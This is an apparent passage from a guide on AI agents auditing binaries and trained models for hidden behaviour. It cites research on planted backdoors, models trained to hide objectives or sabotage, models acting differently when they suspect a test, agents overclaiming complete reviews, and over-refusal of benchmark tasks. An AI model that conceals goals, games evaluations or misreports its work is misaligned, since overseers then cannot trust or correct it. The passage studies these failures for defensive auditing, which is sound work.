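Compilers also rearrange code to make it faster. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) explains that a compiler may copy a routine into the places that call it, write out a loop as repeated blocks and change the order of instructions. A binary could therefore contain nine copies of the late-fee rule and no separate late-fee routine. Many binaries keep a table of routine names, known as symbols, but companies often remove it before releasing a program.

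### Working back from bytes to rules

An agent usually starts with a disassembler, which translates bytes into processor instructions. In an example binary from Grabowski and colleagues, the bytes `b9 01 00 00 00` are an instruction to put the number 1 in a register. A disassembler that starts one byte too late reads the other four bytes as two additions to memory, which are also valid instructions, so nothing looks wrong.

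No disassembler can always tell which bytes are instructions and which are data, such as prices. The reason is the same as for call graphs. Suppose a program jumps to a block of bytes when it finishes its other work. The block is code only if that work finishes, and no general method can determine whether it will. Disassemblers therefore rely on rules of thumb. One that follows jumps from the program's starting point can miss code that the program reaches through a computed address. One that decodes every byte in order may misread a price table as instructions.

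Next, a decompiler groups the instructions into functions and guesses what kind of value each variable holds. A wrong guess can hide a rule. The eight bytes at 00104010 are 1.02 when read as a decimal number but about 4.6 quintillion when read as a whole number, which would be hard to recognize as a late fee.

The choice of decompiler also matters. Grabowski and colleagues tried three on Caddy, a web server written in Go. Of the two free tools, Ghidra took 40 minutes to load the file and returned incorrect data, and Radare2 produced poor code. The commercial tool, IDA Pro, loaded the file in five minutes and produced usable code. An agent that has only the free tools should say so in its report, because the decompiler may be the reason it failed to find a rule.

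The agent then replaces placeholder names with meaningful ones. Once it decides that the value at offset 0x20 is the amount due, every other function that uses that offset becomes easier to read. But if it wrongly calls the value a deposit, it will misread every function that changes a bill as one that changes a deposit. The agent should therefore mark each name as a guess until a second piece of evidence supports it.

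Test runs can provide that evidence. The agent can run the program on bills 30 and 31 days overdue, or use a debugger to pause it at the comparison and read the values in memory. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (Radey, West and Fawaz, 2026) describes problems with this approach. Some programs use time limits to block observation, and an agent that stops to think between commands can easily exceed them. A hostile program might also trick an agent into running harmful commands, and several of the systems the paper reviews let the agent run any command it chose, so the tests should be run on an isolated machine.

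### SRE-Bench

Most tests of this skill use small puzzles or public programs that a model may remember. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 19 private programs written from scratch, averaging about 17,000 lines each. The work took experts more than 5,000 hours. The resulting benchmark, SRE-Bench, includes games, file compressors, network software, harmless imitations of malware, and firmware (the software built into a device).

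The researchers compiled 16 of the programs in 16 ways each, half of them with protections against analysis, and the three firmware programs in two ways each. This produced 262 binaries, each with six tasks that software can grade, for a total of 1,572 tasks.

When the benchmark appeared in August 2026, the best agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, fully solved 31.5 percent of the binaries, completing all six tasks for each. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model had fully solved 88.0 percent in one attempt, but under different conditions. The August agents had at most 500 steps and six hours, and the models' safeguards against misuse were on. OpenAI ran its model with no safeguards and no budget limit. Spence and colleagues have since published results for both models under both sets of conditions.

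| Conditions and measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Limits and safeguards on, share of graded binaries | 31.5% | 82.3% |
| Limits and safeguards on, share of all 262 | 30.5% | 56.9% |
| No limits or safeguards, one attempt | 55.8% | 88.0% |
| No limits or safeguards, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

The 88.0 percent should therefore be compared with 55.8 percent, which is still a large improvement in one model generation. The first two rows differ because GPT-6 Astra produced a gradable result for only 181 binaries, largely due to its refusing many of the others on safety grounds. None of its runs on games or firmware counted, so the 82.3 percent leaves out the 64 game binaries. GPT-5.6 Sol did not fully solve any of those 64, according to Vals AI's public leaderboard, *SRE Bench* (2026).

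The games are the part of the benchmark most like an audit. Each has six hidden behaviors that the manual doesn't mention and never occur in normal play. The agent must work out their triggers from the binary. Without limits or safeguards, GPT-6 Astra found all six in about 68 percent of its attempts, while it fully solved the compressor tasks in more than 99 percent. One likely reason is that an agent can test a decoder on a file, but the games show no message when a hidden behavior occurs.

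The best-of-four result is less useful to an auditor than it looks, because it depends on the benchmark's private grader. For 69 of the 262 binaries, GPT-6 Astra submitted both correct and incorrect solutions, and the grader identified the correct ones. A utility with four conflicting accounts of its tariff library has no such grader, though it could test each account against past bills.

Stripping symbol names from the binaries affected weaker models most. The four weakest lost 50 to 71 percent of their score, while GPT-6 Astra lost nothing. For most models, the protections had a larger effect than stripping names. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 5.33 tasks out of six on unprotected binaries and 0.32 on protected ones. GPT-6 Astra's average fell by only 0.10, but each task it completed cost about one and a half times as much.

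The researchers also added notices to the binaries asking AI agents not to analyze them. Capable agents recognized the notices as inert, and one notice helped an agent find the code it was meant to protect.

Spence and colleagues tested size and novelty separately on unprotected compressors. GPT-5.5 solved all eight versions of a private compressor with about 1,100 lines, and all eight of a public one with about 200 changed lines. It solved only three of eight when the program was both private and large. A tariff library that no model has seen could be hard for the same reasons, even if nobody concealed anything in it.

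### Planted backdoors and false alarms

In SRE-Bench, the agent is told that there is something to find. An auditor may not know whether there is, and must also judge clean programs correctly. Grabowski and colleagues tested this with BinaryAudit, which uses open-source network programs such as web servers. They added backdoors (hidden features that give an outsider access) and compiled the programs without symbols. In most tasks, the agent had to decide whether a program had a backdoor and, if so, give the address of the function that contained it.

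In February 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49 percent of the tasks. When given clean programs, the models reported nonexistent backdoors or other problems 28 percent of the time. For example, Gemini 3 Pro reported that a program ran the value of a setting as a command, but the source code only checked that the value was a number.

In one of Opus's misses, the researchers had changed `dnsmasq`, a program that assigns network addresses, to run any command that arrived in a certain field of a message. Opus found the function and the line that ran the command, but treated this as the program's normal way of running scripts. It never checked where the command came from or returned to the function. This is more worrying than a failure to look. An auditing agent could dismiss a suspicious billing rule in the same way, and a record of every function it had opened would still list that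 one as covered.

Updated scores in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* show that detection and false alarm rates do not have to rise together. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 49 percent of the tasks but raised false alarms on 17 percent of clean programs. GPT-5.2 Codex, on its highest setting, solved 46 percent with no false alarms. The scores exclude the GPT-6 models and recent Claude models, which would probably do much better.

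A false alarm rate of 17 percent is too high for screening. If a company checked 1,000 programs and one had a backdoor, an agent with Gemini's rates would flag about 170 clean programs and have roughly an even chance of flagging the one with the backdoor. Grabowski and colleagues suggest that a practical tool should flag fewer than one clean program in 100,000.

AI screening can still add to other checks. In *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025), the malware-scanning service VirusTotal describes running an AI system on 9,981 new Apple binaries in one day. The system found several malicious programs that no antivirus product had flagged and helped identify 30 antivirus false alarms. These results do not show how much malware the system missed.

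### How agents fail and how they compare with people

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles and recorded which stages of the analysis each run reached, to find where agents get stuck. On the harder puzzles, successful and failed runs were equally likely (54 percent) to work out the relevant branches of the program. But at the next stage, 76 percent of successful runs recognized the main algorithm, compared with 46 percent of failed ones.

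Larger budgets and instructions to keep trying turned only 10 to 15 percent of the targeted failures into successes. Successful agents tended to move from reading the program to writing a script that used what they had learned, while failed agents kept rereading it. The success rates are out of date because all nine models are old, but repeating a search without running a new test is still a reasonable sign that an agent is stuck.

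*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared nine newer models with records of 48 people who had analyzed two small programs for an earlier study by Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026). The models were given the same programs, and neither they nor the people could run them. A grader gave each written report up to seven points for understanding.

| | Network program | Encrypted file manager |
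|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Other people, except the bottom ten | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

The three models matched the best people and took about 11 minutes per program, while the top ten people took 75 minutes on one program and 47 on the other. The source code of both programs was public, so the models may have seen it in training. The other six models did much worse. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the agent made at most two useful tool calls and still wrote a full report.

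The successful models worked very differently from people. On the network program, about 86 percent of the top people's function views were of functions they had already seen, compared with 8 percent for the models. People followed calls from function to function and wrote names and comments into the decompiler as they went. The models jumped around the program, read nearly all of it once and kept their findings in the conversation. They had tools for renaming functions but never used them.

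Reading everything once works well if the program fits in the context window. Doria and colleagues decompiled samples of real software and found that even a window of one million tokens was too small for 39 percent of Windows applications, but for only 2 percent of the programs that come with Linux. On a large binary, an agent that does not write down its conclusions and the names it has assigned could lose them when the harness compacts the conversation.

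### Volkswagen's emissions software

In studies so far, only researchers have hidden the rules. A company or an attacker hiding a rule can plan around what inspectors will examine.

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed regulators' laboratory exhaust tests, in which a driver followed a published schedule of speeds with the car on rollers. The engine software compared each drive with the known test schedules and kept the emissions controls working fully if they matched. On the road, it often reduced them. This is harder than ordinary black-box testing because the test itself triggered the rule. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test.

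*A Hacker's Look at Dieselgate* (2015) describes the software of one Volkswagen Sharan, a car that injects a fluid called AdBlue to break down nitrogen oxides. When a drive departed from the official European test, the dose fell to zero. The car still used some AdBlue in other road driving, so an inspector who checked only whether the system ever worked outside the laboratory would have found that it did.

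In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by putting portable measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another up to 20 times. Regulators pressed the company for an explanation, and in September 2015 it admitted installing software to defeat the tests.

The road tests showed that the cars behaved differently, but not which rule caused the difference. Contag, Li and colleagues found the rule in the engine computer's firmware (*How They Did It*, 2017). Technical documents described it as part of a function for controlling engine noise, so a reader who trusted that description would have had little reason to examine it.

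Contag and colleagues then wrote a program, CurveDiff, that searched other firmware for the same kind of check. *How they did it* (2017), a summary of the study, reports that CurveDiff successfully analyzed 924 firmware files and found the test-detection code in 406 of them. At least one test profile was active in 333 of those files, and none was active in the other 73. UC San Diego, where three of the researchers worked, explains that carmakers switched on the code by entering specific parameters. As with the utility's settings table, an auditor needed both the program and its settings to know what a particular car would do.

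### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Anyone could inspect its source code in a public repository. Over more than two years, a contributor using the name Jia Tan gained the maintainer's trust and the authority to publish releases. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions with a backdoor.

The repository contained the harmful code, disguised as test data. A compression project needs damaged and unusual files to test its tools, so unreadable test files were not suspicious. The script that extracted the code and built it into the program was only in the release package, the bundle of files that Linux distributors download and compile. Such packages often include automatically generated build scripts that are not in the repository, so an extra script did not look suspicious either.

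A reviewer who read all the source code in the repository would therefore have missed the step that activated the backdoor. Ordinary tests would not have revealed it, because compression still worked. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins also loaded the altered library, which let anyone with a particular secret key run commands.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring the speed of an unrelated database when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to the XZ library, compared its release package with its repository, and published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the new versions had reached most stable Linux systems.

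Freund found the backdoor unintentionally, by investigating an unexplained measurement until he found its cause. The two bills that the billing agent's rules could not explain are the same kind of evidence as that measurement.

### The Newag trains

In 2022, several trains made by the Polish company Newag would not start after maintenance at an independent workshop, SPS. The mechanics had followed the manufacturer's instructions and found no mechanical or electrical faults, and the onboard computers reported that the trains were ready to run. The trains looked sound because the inspection did not cover the software that controlled whether the motors could start.

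SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security researchers. One of them was Michał Kowalczyk, who later worked on BinaryAudit. They copied the software from the trains' control computers and reverse engineered it. In December 2023, they publicly reported that the software disabled a train under certain conditions. One condition was that the train had stood still for too long, as it would during a major repair. Another used the train's GPS position, and the coordinates in the software matched workshops belonging to Newag's competitors. Newag denies adding the locks and has sued the researchers.

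Testing alone could have misled the mechanics. A train that ran normally on the track might lock itself only after days in a particular place, and moving it elsewhere to investigate could have changed one of the conditions for locking. The coordinates in the binary were much easier to interpret, because they could be looked up on a map.

### Checking that the inspected program is the one that runs

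In all three cases, the inspectors did not examine everything that mattered in use. Volkswagen's cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, but under different conditions. The public XZ repository differed from the package that distributors compiled. At SPS, the mechanics inspected the train but not its control program. An auditing agent should therefore establish early whether it is reading the files the live system uses, with the same settings and under normal conditions.

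For a binary, part of this check is a simple comparison of hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Changing even one byte of a file almost certainly changes its hash. The agent can compare the hash of its copy of the tariff library with the hashes of the copies on every production server. If one server has an older version, the agent has to analyze that version too.

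Someone auditing source code also has to show that it produces the binary in use. A reproducible build makes this possible, because anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets a byte-for-byte identical file. Many builds fail this test for harmless reasons, such as recording the time of compilation or the name of a folder on the programmer's computer. Developers have to remove such differences before a mismatch is useful evidence of a problem. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has done this for most of its packages.

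Suppose the utility rebuilds its 400 programs and compares them with the production files. It finds that 391 are identical, six differ only in a recorded date, and three contain different instructions. The agent has read the source of all 400, but the rules it found in those three may not apply to real bills. It should decompile the production versions and look for the differences. The cause may be innocent, such as an emergency fix that somebody made on the server and never copied to the repository. If the utility no longer has the original compiler, the comparison becomes much harder, because a newer one will produce different instructions from the same source.

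A reproducible build would not have been enough to expose the XZ backdoor. Anyone who rebuilt the program from the release package would have reproduced the backdoor too, and the matching files would have looked reassuring. The useful check was to compare the package with the repository. Verification has to start from the source that reviewers read and cover every generated file up to the program on the server.

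The compiler is also part of that chain. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how a compiler could insert a backdoor that appears in no source code, not even the compiler's own. Two people who used the same bad compiler would get identical bad files. David A. Wheeler later developed a defense that uses a second, independent compiler to check the first. Few billing audits would need that check, but an agent can at least record which compiler the utility used and whether anyone checked it.

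The agent has no source to rebuild for the tariff library, so the fingerprint can show only that it analyzed the right file. The agent still needs the settings the library reads in production and a sample of real charges. If its reading of the decompiled code predicts a charge of 71.00 for 500 kilowatt-hours and customers paid 74.20, either that reading is wrong or something outside the file affects the price.

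## Auditing components that are trained models

Unlike the tariff library, whose rules somebody wrote even if the source code is lost, the utility's fraud-scoring model has no rules written by a person. The vendor gave a training program many past accounts, each labeled fraudulent or honest. The program adjusted the large set of numbers that makes up the model until the model's scores roughly matched the labels.

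An auditing agent can get part of the inventory entry from ordinary code. Suppose the billing program adds a $150 deposit to the bill of any account that scores above 0.8. A file reader will find the amount and the threshold in the program, but not the reason one account scores 0.83 and another 0.41.

Reading a trained model's weights does not help much. A small neural network that takes 40 facts about an account and has two layers of 100 units contains 40 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 = 14,100 weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. If the model treats customers with prepaid meters as riskier, that rule may be spread across many weights, which also contribute to other patterns.

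### Training data, outputs and internal activity

Training data can suggest what a model has learned. If a fraud model's labels came from inspectors who mostly visited one district, the model may score that district too high. The data cannot confirm this, because the model may have learned a different pattern that fits the same labels. The vendor may also refuse to share the data.

The agent can also change one fact about an account and check whether the score changes. If only the postcode changes and the score rises from 0.62 to 0.84, the postcode matters for that account. It may not matter for the next one, because the effect of one fact depends on the others. Even 40 yes-or-no facts have about 1.1 trillion combinations to test.

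*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) automates this kind of experiment for language models. In one case, 26 of 30 answers from Google's Gemma 3 gave the wrong range of results for a short function with parameters named `max` and `min`. When an agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers, so Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic. A full investigation takes 5 to 15 such experiments and costs one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured effects of the edits, but warn that many of the agent's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

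With a copy of the model, an auditor can also record its activations, the numbers its units calculate while processing an input. Interpretability tools are meant to make these readable. A sparse autoencoder splits them into features with short labels, and an activation oracle is a second model trained to answer questions about them. The auditor can also steer the model by adding a chosen pattern to its activations and observing how the output changes. None of this is possible if the vendor keeps the model on its own servers and returns only scores.

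The experiments described below on finding hidden behavior all used language models, which an auditor can question in words. Their success rates are at best a rough guide to how often an auditor would find hidden behavior in a fraud model that returns a single number.

### Early audits of planted behavior

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They had trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, even when those ratings were wrong. Reward models are programs that grade answers during training. One of the grading errors the researchers invented was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it did not belong. They also trained the model to conceal its objective.

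Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective by searching the training data, trying unusual prompts and using sparse autoencoders. The fourth failed; it could only send the model messages and had no access to its weights or training data. One team's failure is weak evidence, but *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites another game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

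Anthropic next tried agents in place of people. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three. The first investigated the model from the human teams' game, using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, and succeeded 13 percent of the time, according to an unofficial summary of the paper. The second built tests for behaviors that a researcher specified, and 88 percent of its tests measured what they were meant to. The third held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviors. The first and third agents' results are not comparable, because the first had to work out an underlying objective, while the third only had to reveal odd behavior.

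### AuditBench

A handful of test models is too few to show which tools help an auditing agent. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56, all from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing programs that pass specific tests without solving the problem. For each model, they planted one behavior using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. They built one model for each combination (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

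An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run, it worked until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the planted behavior. A run succeeded if a grading model judged at least one guess correct, which is a generous standard for an audit because the other nine could be false.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
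| Chat plus one of three special prompting methods | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same methods, with a helper model writing many prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat plus summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat plus steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three prompting methods are supplying the first words of the model's answer, having it continue plain text outside the chat format, and having it write the user's next message. The third method revealed that the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, a behavior that rarely showed up in ordinary chat. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

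The model's output effectively revealed its trigger, which a black-box tester would otherwise have had to guess. A fraud model cannot write sample accounts, so an auditor cannot find a trigger this way.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. On models trained with documents, the best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs. The hardest group was trained on example conversations and then explicitly penalized for confessing. On these models, average success was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Interpretability tools helped modestly on the easiest group and slightly worsened results on the models trained with penalties.

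### Good tools that do not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce accurate evidence when they tested it alone but still not improve the agent's results. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

Agents often ignored useful tools or used them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never called it. When agents could supply the first words of an answer, they often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. The helper model helped so much because it did this work for the agents.

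Some tools also drew agents away from methods that worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them asked about ideas taken from the summaries. Agents found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in 37 with the summaries. Steering models toward honesty led them to admit to faults they did not have, which the agents then investigated.

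The third explanation is that agents can have relevant evidence without forming the right hypothesis from it. On the model that faked solutions to programming problems, a sparse autoencoder highlighted features about the format of competitive programming tasks. The agents then asked the model generic coding questions and never checked for faked solutions. Another model grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this, but the agents attributed it to flattery.

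Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may narrow the gap. Until someone measures that, an auditor who gives an agent a new tool should test the two together, because the tool's own accuracy is a poor guide to what the agent will find with it.

### Three saboteurs and a lost warning

An agent can also find evidence and leave it out of its conclusions. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours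 to review the results.

The researcher classified all five correctly. The automated auditor scored and summarized the individual conversations almost perfectly, but its own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs because combining the results hid the warnings. For example, if 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is only 2.08. The researcher succeeded by opening the conversations with the highest scores.

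This case was easier because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, but harder because the two harmless versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, and their erratic behavior helped obscure the signs of sabotage. Similarly, an agent auditing the fraud model would look at the individual accounts with the strangest scores before trusting an average error rate.

### Models that recognize a test

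A language model can work out from context that it is probably being tested, whereas Volkswagen's engine software had to match a drive against stored test schedules. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. According to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of the runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests. Auditors should therefore expect some current models to routinely suspect that they are being tested.

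A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the same line, the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

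Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured had a large effect. A false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. This may also explain Fable's response, because the added line revealed that the benchmark was about behavior.

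Researchers can also interfere directly with a model's suspicion that it is being tested. An Anthropic system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* describes suppressing an internal signal that separates tests from ordinary conversations. The model then misbehaved moderately more often, so its normal test results had made it look somewhat better behaved than it was. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit conversations. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little idea of the effect's size or direction.

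The fraud model is unlikely to detect that it is being tested, but it may still score invented accounts oddly if they differ from the accounts it was trained on. The agent can mostly avoid this by using real past accounts whose live scores the utility stored. If the test copy gives them different scores, the utility is running a different version of the model or feeding it different data.

### Planted and natural behavior

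Every success rate above comes from behavior that researchers planted, and a natural flaw may be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that brief, narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, which may leave clearer traces than a flaw that emerged gradually. But training a model not to confess makes planted behavior harder to find, and a natural flaw may not have that protection.

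*Would this change your answer?* contains the best evidence that results may not transfer. Karvonen and colleagues collected natural behaviors, like Gemma's mistake with the parameter names, and asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change them. Some agents could use one of three interpretability tools, all of which had helped in earlier games with planted behavior. None of the tools improved the predictions. They didn't help agents running GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, and overnight automatic tuning by Claude Fable 5 made no difference.

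The tools' outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. One tool's outputs did so for 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered. However, predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering an unknown behavior, so the tools may have failed partly because of the task and not only because the behaviors were natural.

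Audit results also depend on how researchers plant the behavior. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an agent searching for biases planted in models that answer clinical questions. With black-box tools, the agent did much better on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79), so a benchmark full of such models would make auditing look easy.

The reply to the objection is that only planted behavior, like a planted database trigger, has a right answer known in advance. Nobody has a full list of a model's natural flaws, so nobody can calculate an audit's recall for them. Karvonen and colleagues do get right answers for natural behavior by running each edit and measuring its effect. This shows whether a particular cause produces a particular behavior, but not how many behaviors remain unfound.

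The utility could ask the vendor to train a copy of the fraud model on data altered to include a false link, such as one between prepaid meters and fraud, and see whether the agent finds it. The vendor would first have to check that the copy had learned the link. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports such a check on 13 AuditBench models, apparently the smaller versions built on the Qwen model. To pass, a model had to show its planted behavior in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Only seven passed, so an agent that reported nothing unusual about one of the other six might have been marked wrong for an accurate description. Sheshadri and colleagues also did not remove Llama's existing quirks, so an agent that correctly reported one of those instead of the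 planted behavior would have scored zero.

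## What agents say after an incomplete inspection

An agent has to write a report at the end of an audit, even if it hasn't read everything. Suppose the billing agent opened 340 of the utility's 400 programs. It can disclose that 60 are unread, leave the number out, or write that it reviewed all 400. The last option is overclaiming, which means reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. The agent can tell from its tool calls which programs it never opened, whereas it may have no sign of a gap when a tool silently shortens a list.

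### OverclaimBench

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents disclose such gaps. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a security review of a company's infrastructure settings (100 files)
- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
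- a check of mathematical proofs before sign-off (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next round of work (519 documents)

Nothing prevented the agents from finishing. The tools worked, and the largest task, at about 381,000 tokens, fit within the smallest context window among the eight commercial models, which was 500,000 tokens. The prompts did not pressure the agents to cut corners, and they included a request to report how the agents had scoped the review.

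Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, leaving 1,140 runs. To measure coverage, the researchers counted a file as touched if the output of an agent's tools included at least one line of text found only in that file. A judging model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each report with the list of untouched files.

| What happened in the run | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
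|---|---|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 366 | n/a | 32.4% |
| Agent skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Agent skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Agent skipped files and disclosed it | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |

The agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 percent of runs. In about four fifths of those runs, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest misleading rate, at 59.0 percent of its incomplete runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest, at 96.2 percent. All of Opus 5's misleading reports contained a false claim. Grok 4.6 made a false claim in only 9.8 percent of its incomplete runs but omitted the gap in 65.9 percent, so a reader who looked only for false statements would miss most of its misleading reports.

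The last column of the table covers defects the researchers planted, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents reported 83.2 percent of defects when their tools had returned every line needed to identify them, and 1.8 percent otherwise. Agents that disclosed a gap missed the most defects, partly because disclosure was more common on the proofs, where defects were hard to find. The other rows also pool all five tasks, so the mix of tasks may explain some of the difference between 58.2 and 32.4 percent. But a reader who is told that a review was partial still has a reason to look further.

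An agent can read a file and still misreport its contents. When the researchers gave a model a single defective proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form and then approved it. The faulty step was the only one without a justification, yet in those same runs the model reported that every step had one. An auditing agent could similarly read an unusual late-fee rule and write down the usual one.

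These rates come from only five tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They also used a lenient test that counted a file as touched if the agent read one line of it. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8 percent read less than half of the lines, so a stricter test would have found more incomplete reviews.

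A run counted as incomplete if the agent skipped even one of the 519 files. Most of the false claims did not come from near misses like that, which would have been less serious. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

### Reviews with subagents

One way to get through more of the files is to divide them among subagents. Smyth and colleagues tested this with three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models in another 1,200 runs, requiring subagents in half of them and prohibiting subagents in the other half.

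| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews with the gap disclosed | 66 | 12 |

Subagents improved the reviews. They also reduced the total number of misleading reports from 276 to 183, because fewer reviews were incomplete. But when a review with subagents was incomplete, the agent disclosed the gap only 6 percent of the time, versus 19 percent without subagents. Claude Fable 5 disclosed the gap in 20 of 57 incomplete reviews when it worked alone, and in none of 22 when it used subagents.

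The incomplete reviews with subagents probably had smaller gaps than those without. A lead agent may also not know which files its subagents skipped. The experiment did not test either explanation, but a utility that has subagents read its programs should not rely on the lead agent's account of what the subagents covered.

### Reports from real coding work

OverclaimBench was hard by design, so its rates may not apply to everyday work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents against records of what the agents had done. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37 percent). In OverclaimBench, 55 percent of all runs ended in a misleading report, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because Yang and colleagues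 counted false claims of any kind.

They also classified 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them. The largest group, 110 claims, overstated how complete the work was. In one case, a developer wanted dropdown lists instead of text boxes for choosing a domain. The agent changed one form, confirmed that the program still compiled and reported, "All changes are in place". The page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, and those still used text boxes. The agent had done the work it described but had not found every place that needed the change, which is also how an inventory ends up incomplete.

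Admissions of incomplete work seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure. The sample is small, but it suggests that a reader can usually trust an admitted gap and should spend the time checking claims of completeness.

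### Agents that stop searching too early

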